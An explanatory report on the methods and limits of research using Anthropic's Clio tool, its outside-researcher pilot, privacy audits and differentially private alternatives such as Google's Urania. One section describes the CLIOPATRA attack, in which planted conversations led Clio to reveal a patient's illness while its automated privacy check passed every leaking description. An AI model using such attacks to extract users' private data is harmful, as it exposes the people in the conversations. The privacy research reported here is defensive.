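All of these studies rely on Claude's reading of conversations that the researchers mostly cannot check. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*, published in August 2026, contains advice on interpreting the results, written for outside researchers in a pilot programme. The advice has no named authors, so it is Anthropic's position and not necessarily McCain's.

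Suppose a researcher runs Clio on 1,000 conversations like Rosa's with the facet "What did Claude do wrong?", and Claude made a real mistake in 20 of them. The question doesn't allow for the answer "nothing", so Claude finds a fault in the other 980 too. In Rosa's case, it might criticize itself for explaining a tenant's rights without being a lawyer. If it gives similar answers for 400 conversations, Clio may group them in a cluster called "Gave uncredentialed legal advice". A careless reader would conclude that Claude had failed all 1,000 users, 400 of them in this way, when the true failure rate was 2%. Anthropic recommends adding an option such as "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations.

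The cluster's name is also a problem, because Clio's instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This helps staff look for abuse but makes the descriptions harsher than the typical conversation deserves. Anthropic gives the example of Claude labelling a correct answer "overconfidence" because it lacked hedging.

The number 400 isn't reliable either. If the researcher ran Clio again on the same conversations, Claude might word its summaries differently, and the cluster might split into one of 250 and another of 150. Each conversation can also belong to only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and to use clusters only to understand what each category contains.

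Clio's published accuracy figures come from 2024 tests of facets about the topic of a conversation. The tests did not check whether Claude can judge its own behaviour or a user's emotional state, so the figures are not evidence that a cluster about sycophancy or loneliness is accurate. In one case, Anthropic removed an entire facet from an Oxford research group's results because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading clusters.

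By this standard, the main percentages in the disempowerment and guidance studies are more reliable than the details around them. The percentages come from fixed categories, which the researchers compared with human judgements on at least a small set of conversations. But Sharma and colleagues estimated how common particular behaviours were by having Claude interpret descriptions of clusters of conversations. In one case, 132 descriptions represented 7,200 conversations. The quotations in those descriptions illustrate what users and Claude wrote but don't reproduce it word for word.

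### What interviews, surveys and trials add

Someone has to ask Rosa what happened to her roof, because better classification will not reveal it. Deep Ganguli, who leads the Societal Impacts team, told The Verge about an approach that would combine usage data with surveys and interviews. In the article, McCain identifies the gap but does not propose a particular method for closing it.

Anthropic has since interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users about how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. The guidance study suggests using the same interviewing tool to contact people after Claude has advised them. Interviews can reveal people's motives and later decisions, but those who agree to take part may differ from other users, and they can only guess what they would have done without Claude.

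Surveys of the general public also reach people who never use AI. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic found that only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That finding is evidence of respondents' opinions, but it doesn't measure how AI has affected them.

Surveying the same people over time comes closer to showing AI's effects. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. Usage data would have shown only that they had left, but the researchers could still ask how they were. They found that sustained companionship with AI predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Nearly two thirds of the original group did not answer the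 second survey, though the researchers corrected for this statistically. They also did not choose at random who kept using a companion, so people who were already getting lonelier may have been more likely to continue.

A randomised trial deals with that problem by assigning people to use a system or not. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a wellbeing app called Flourish on students over a semester. Loneliness fell in both groups, but it fell faster among the students who had the app. If the researchers had looked only at the app's users, they would have credited the app with the whole improvement, including the part that came from settling in at university. This trial is closer to what Topol asked for, but a semester is still short, and results for an app designed to improve wellbeing may not carry over to a general chatbot such as Claude.

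## Privacy, publication and outside access to usage data

The Verge reported in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* that McCain was surprised the team could be so open about the failings of Anthropic's safety classifiers. According to the article, the team published these failings hoping other companies would look for their own weaknesses. McCain added that Anthropic later made Clio an "important part of our safety monitoring stack".

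These remarks concern what Anthropic lets its own staff publish, not who else should see the data. In 2023 McCain and two co-authors asked social media platforms to give researchers access to more of their records, but it is not clear from the public record whether McCain would ask the same of AI companies.

Hayden Field, who wrote the Verge article, notes that the team's work is "subject to approval from Anthropic", unlike research at the universities and non-profits where most of its members used to work. Deep Ganguli, the team's leader, told Field that the team's job is to find "inconvenient truths" that companies have incentives not to publicise, and that the leadership had always supported this. Other members said they had seen no tangible reason to worry so far. These accounts are decent evidence about the past, but readers see only the papers that Anthropic approved, so even many candid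 papers can't show whether the company has ever held one back.

In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo reports a broader complaint among researchers that AI companies release only the data they want people to see. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," says Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of the public dataset WildChat, gives an example of what may be left out: recent reports from two AI companies did not mention erotic content. The Clio paper, however, did discuss sexually explicit requests.

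### Conversations collected without the companies' help

Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that tries to supply the missing source of usage data. Its researchers pooled seven existing datasets of conversations that users had agreed to share. They contain 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025 between 5,000 people and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok.

The platform's main advantage is that it covers rival products. Researchers can apply the same categories to Claude and ChatGPT and see whether people use them differently, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can do with its own records alone. Shayne Longpre, the other co-lead, told Guo that "no single company report tells the whole story".

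The collection is small, though. If its conversations were divided evenly among the models, each would have about 470, and a use that makes up 1% of a model's conversations would appear about five times. People who agree to share their conversations may also differ from those who refuse, or may avoid certain subjects because they know someone will read what they write. The data ends in 2025, so it includes none of the models people use now.

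The way researchers collect public datasets can also distort the behaviour they record. WildChat's first release came from two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine learning models, so its users were probably more technical than most. *ShareChat* (2025), which introduces another public dataset, criticises earlier collections for putting every model behind the same generic interface. People normally use a particular product, and its tools influence what they ask for.

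Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is much larger. Between July 2025 and June 2026, a panel of 73,852 US volunteers let the project collect their ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers analysed 3.4 million of them. Health was the most common subject, at about one conversation in ten. Reuel's objection is therefore weaker for ChatGPT than it was, since outsiders now have data to compare with OpenAI's figures, but the panel does not cover Claude.

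### Anthropic's pilot with three outside groups

In 2026 Anthropic ran a pilot that let outside researchers use its data to investigate their own questions. Anthropic (2026) describes the pilot in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, and believes it is the first time outside researchers have run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. The Societal Impacts team ran it with Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. McCain belongs to that team, but Anthropic's appendix attributes the decisions to the team as a whole, so the pilot's terms are Anthropic's policy and may not reflect McCain's own views.

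In the pilot, each research group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran Clio on roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received cluster descriptions and counts but did not see any conversations. All the conversations came from individual users' accounts, so the pilot did not cover business customers.

The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the partners could publish whatever they found, however inconvenient. These are fairly generous terms, although "confidential information" could cover a lot if the company chose to read it broadly. Anthropic also picked the partners, from groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the runs, and had the final say over which results to hand over. Its staff read every cluster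 description first and withheld or edited a few:

| Partner | Conversations studied | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT Lab | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures exclude the one facet that Anthropic removed entirely because of its wording. Anthropic gave the partners a reason for each removal and later published the same data they had received.

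Accounts differ on what Anthropic removed. Anthropic says it shared most clusters that described misuse and withheld only those explaining how users got around its safeguards. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in the SALT Lab's paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, that Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies, amounting to fewer than 5%. If they are right, the data would understate misuse.

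### Trial runs and the SALT Lab's findings

Anthropic's researchers refine a question over several weeks, looking at results from real conversations after each revision. Outside partners could not do this because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They practised on WildChat instead, where they could read the conversations and check Claude's answers.

For each question, Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with Claude's, which matched 56% of the time. They then rewrote the instructions until all the labels matched. This is a weak test because they checked the instructions on the same conversations they used to revise them. Even on ten new conversations, a classifier that is right 75% of the time would get a perfect score about once in 18 attempts.

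They also tried the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers spread across the categories. On a scale where 0 means every conversation gets the same label and 1 means all labels are equally common, their question about the stakes of a task scored 0.75. The question therefore separates conversations, but the score doesn't measure whether it separates them correctly. WildChat's casual users also caused a problem. According to Anthropic, some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when Clio applied them to Claude's users.

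The SALT Lab's best-known finding is that people use Claude for serious work. Shao and colleagues classed 44% of tasks as consequential, meaning they affected other people, were hard to undo or carried high costs, and another 12% as high-stakes. Legal and financial guidance had the largest share of high-stakes conversations, at about 24%. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly gave AI work they were less accountable for.

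In its summary, Anthropic slightly overstates the share of Claude conversations that involved consequential tasks. It reports the share as over half, but the 56% figure covers only conversations that contained a task to assess. Including the 34% of conversations that contained none lowers the share to about 37%, which still represents many conversations about matters such as contracts and financial decisions.

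In 72% of conversations, the person led and Claude assisted. Claude did most of the work in about 18%, though this rose to 59% when people wanted a slide deck. Nearly half of all conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstood request, and users tried to fix the problem in 79% of those. Shao and colleagues argue that friction is often useful because it makes people clarify what they want. But they could not follow how any single conversation recovered, because they had only clusters to work from.

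When Anthropic described the pilot in August, the other two groups had only early results. The Oxford researchers found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. METR found signs that newer models save programmers more time. Anthropic's economists were already studying a similar question, so METR's results are a partial check on their work. A second team can catch a biased interpretation, but if both teams rely on Clio, any errors in Clio will affect both.

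The partnerships began in February, and the SALT Lab's full paper appeared in November. Anthropic found the process slow and expensive by its own standards, though nine months would not surprise many academics. The company has invited other researchers to register their interest but has not yet committed to a larger programme.

### Could someone identify a user?

Before releasing the clusters, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London and asked them to identify users. The specialists had two weeks, $1,000 of Claude credits and the offer of more. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy breach, since the link identified no person or organisation, but plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially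 in future studies.

Anthropic also published its threat model, which describes whom it is defending against and what would count as a successful attack. The assumed attacker is a competent outsider with access to the best AI models, everything Anthropic has published and any other public information. The attack succeeds if it links an identifiable person to a conversation or reveals something sensitive about a person, a small group or a company. Narrowing a cluster of conversations to 20 real people could be enough if the conversations were about ending a relationship, but would matter less if they were about swimming.

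The threat model includes an attacker who plants conversations to influence what Clio publishes, but this attack is considered far too difficult to be worth the reward. Outsiders learn the dates of a sample only after a study. The planted conversations would also have to be drawn at random from a huge number, form a large enough cluster and pass both automated and human review.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz had already tried something similar on a local copy of Clio in *CLIOPATRA*. They added invented medical conversations to 1,000 from WildChat, then planted others designed to make Clio reveal a patient's illness. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom. With Claude models running the system, the attack recovered the illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an educated guess. In tests across four families of models, Clio's automated privacy check passed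 all 163 cluster descriptions that had revealed an illness.

The attack got much harder as the sample grew. Even when the attacker knew five symptoms, the share of patients whose illness the attack could extract with confidence fell from 26% with 1,000 conversations to 2% with 100,000. Anthropic's pilot used 250,000 conversations per study. The experiments also always included the patient's conversation in the sample, whereas in a real study Clio would probably not have selected it.

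The attack shows that one attacker can defeat several of Clio's protections at once, a possibility that Tamkin and colleagues had acknowledged in 2024. It does not show that anyone has extracted a Claude user's secrets, or easily could. Anthropic accepted that such attacks posed a risk but questioned how feasible this one was, and told the researchers that it was exploring better filters and tighter access.

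Annamalai and colleagues do not consider the Imperial audit conclusive, because the auditors worked only from published clusters. Wider access also creates a new kind of attacker, a partner or partner's acquaintance who knows a study's design in advance. Anthropic considers planted conversations and malicious researchers separately, but a researcher who plants conversations would avoid some of the obstacles Anthropic relies on. In the pilot, the conversations dated from April and May, after the partners had joined in February. Sampling only conversations from before a partner joins would remove much of this risk.

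### What a mathematical guarantee adds

Annamalai and colleagues favour differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what gets published. Imagine two samples of conversations that are identical except that one includes Rosa Lind's letter to her landlord. A method *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair of samples *x* and *x′* and every set of possible results *E*:

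Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

The results vary because the method adds random noise. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much Rosa's conversation can change the chance of a given result, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for that limit failing. Suppose a result has a 10% chance of appearing without her conversation. If δ is ignored, adding the conversation can raise that chance to at most about 11% when ε is 0.1, or about 27% when ε is 1.

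The inequality holds regardless of what an attacker knows about Rosa or what else is in the sample. Any conversations the attacker planted would be in both versions, so they cannot weaken the guarantee. Clio's protections, by contrast, depend on Claude following instructions to leave out private details.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google built *Urania*, a differentially private counterpart to Clio. Kairouz worked on both Urania and the attack. Urania adds noise when it chooses the centres of its clusters and when it counts the conversations in each. A model then labels each conversation in a sample with up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and gives the most common keywords to another model, which writes the cluster's description without seeing any conversations.

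Rosa's conversation might add one to each of the counts for "landlord", "repairs" and "letter". At the strictest setting, the noise changes each count by about five on average, which hides her contribution but barely affects the count for a keyword that appears hundreds of times.

The cost is that uncommon subjects disappear too. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public dataset, and measured how many of the topics in Clio's summaries also appeared in Urania's:

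| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topics kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No noise | No noise | 91% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high one. The remaining summaries were decent, and a model used to compare summaries rated Urania's better 62% to 70% of the time. But a tool that loses 92% of topics is of little use for finding things nobody thought to look for, which was Clio's purpose.

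Even the high setting's formal guarantee is not very strict. The separate values of ε, including those for the noise in cluster sizes and in building the keyword list, add up to 5. That total allows Rosa's conversation to make a result almost 150 times more likely. The guarantee also covers single conversations, so it is weaker for someone with several in the sample.

Weak privacy guarantees can still help in practice. Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania with ε set to 25, far above what most experts would accept. With Claude models, 48% of the illnesses the attack named were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. The noise had made Urania name illnesses that nobody in the cluster had.

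Differential privacy also makes it harder to study how two things are related. According to *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer method, earlier tools mostly count one attribute at a time. They could report how many conversations were about law and how many were high-stakes, but not how many were both. The SALT Lab's most interesting results depend on such combinations. Neither approach changes what the company holds, so Anthropic would still have Rosa's letter.

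### How OpenAI and Google publish usage research

Noise damages simple counts much less than it does written descriptions, and OpenAI mainly publishes counts. For its 2025 study of ChatGPT, researchers removed personal details from about 1.1 million conversations and had models sort them into categories. No one on the team saw what users had written, according to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, whose associate David Deming was a co-author.

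OpenAI now updates its usage figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026, broken down by topic, country, age and other attributes. The data leaves out business accounts and the programming tool Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably understates technical and business use. OpenAI adds differentially private noise before publishing the data, which anyone may download and reuse.

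Google published its first comparable report in July 2026. According to Nordqvist's *What Google's new AI study tells us about how we really use AI* (2026), it drew on 15 million anonymised conversations from products including the Gemini app and AI Mode in Search. Google has also used Urania to study what people ask image generators to make. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026), its researchers write that private details in the keywords will not reach the summaries. This is a stronger promise than that of differential privacy, which only limits how likely a disclosure is.

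The companies' figures are hard to compare because they count usage and classify work differently. OpenAI counts messages, while Anthropic and Google mostly count conversations, so a chat with 20 user messages counts 20 times as much as a single question in OpenAI's data but the same as a single question in the other two datasets. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares the companies' methods and finds that Anthropic reported specific job tasks, while OpenAI grouped its results into much broader activities.

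OpenAI's data is the easiest of the three to obtain and has the clearest privacy guarantee, but outsiders can only reanalyse categories that OpenAI chose. Anthropic's pilot let three groups choose their own categories, but its privacy guarantees were weaker and review took months.
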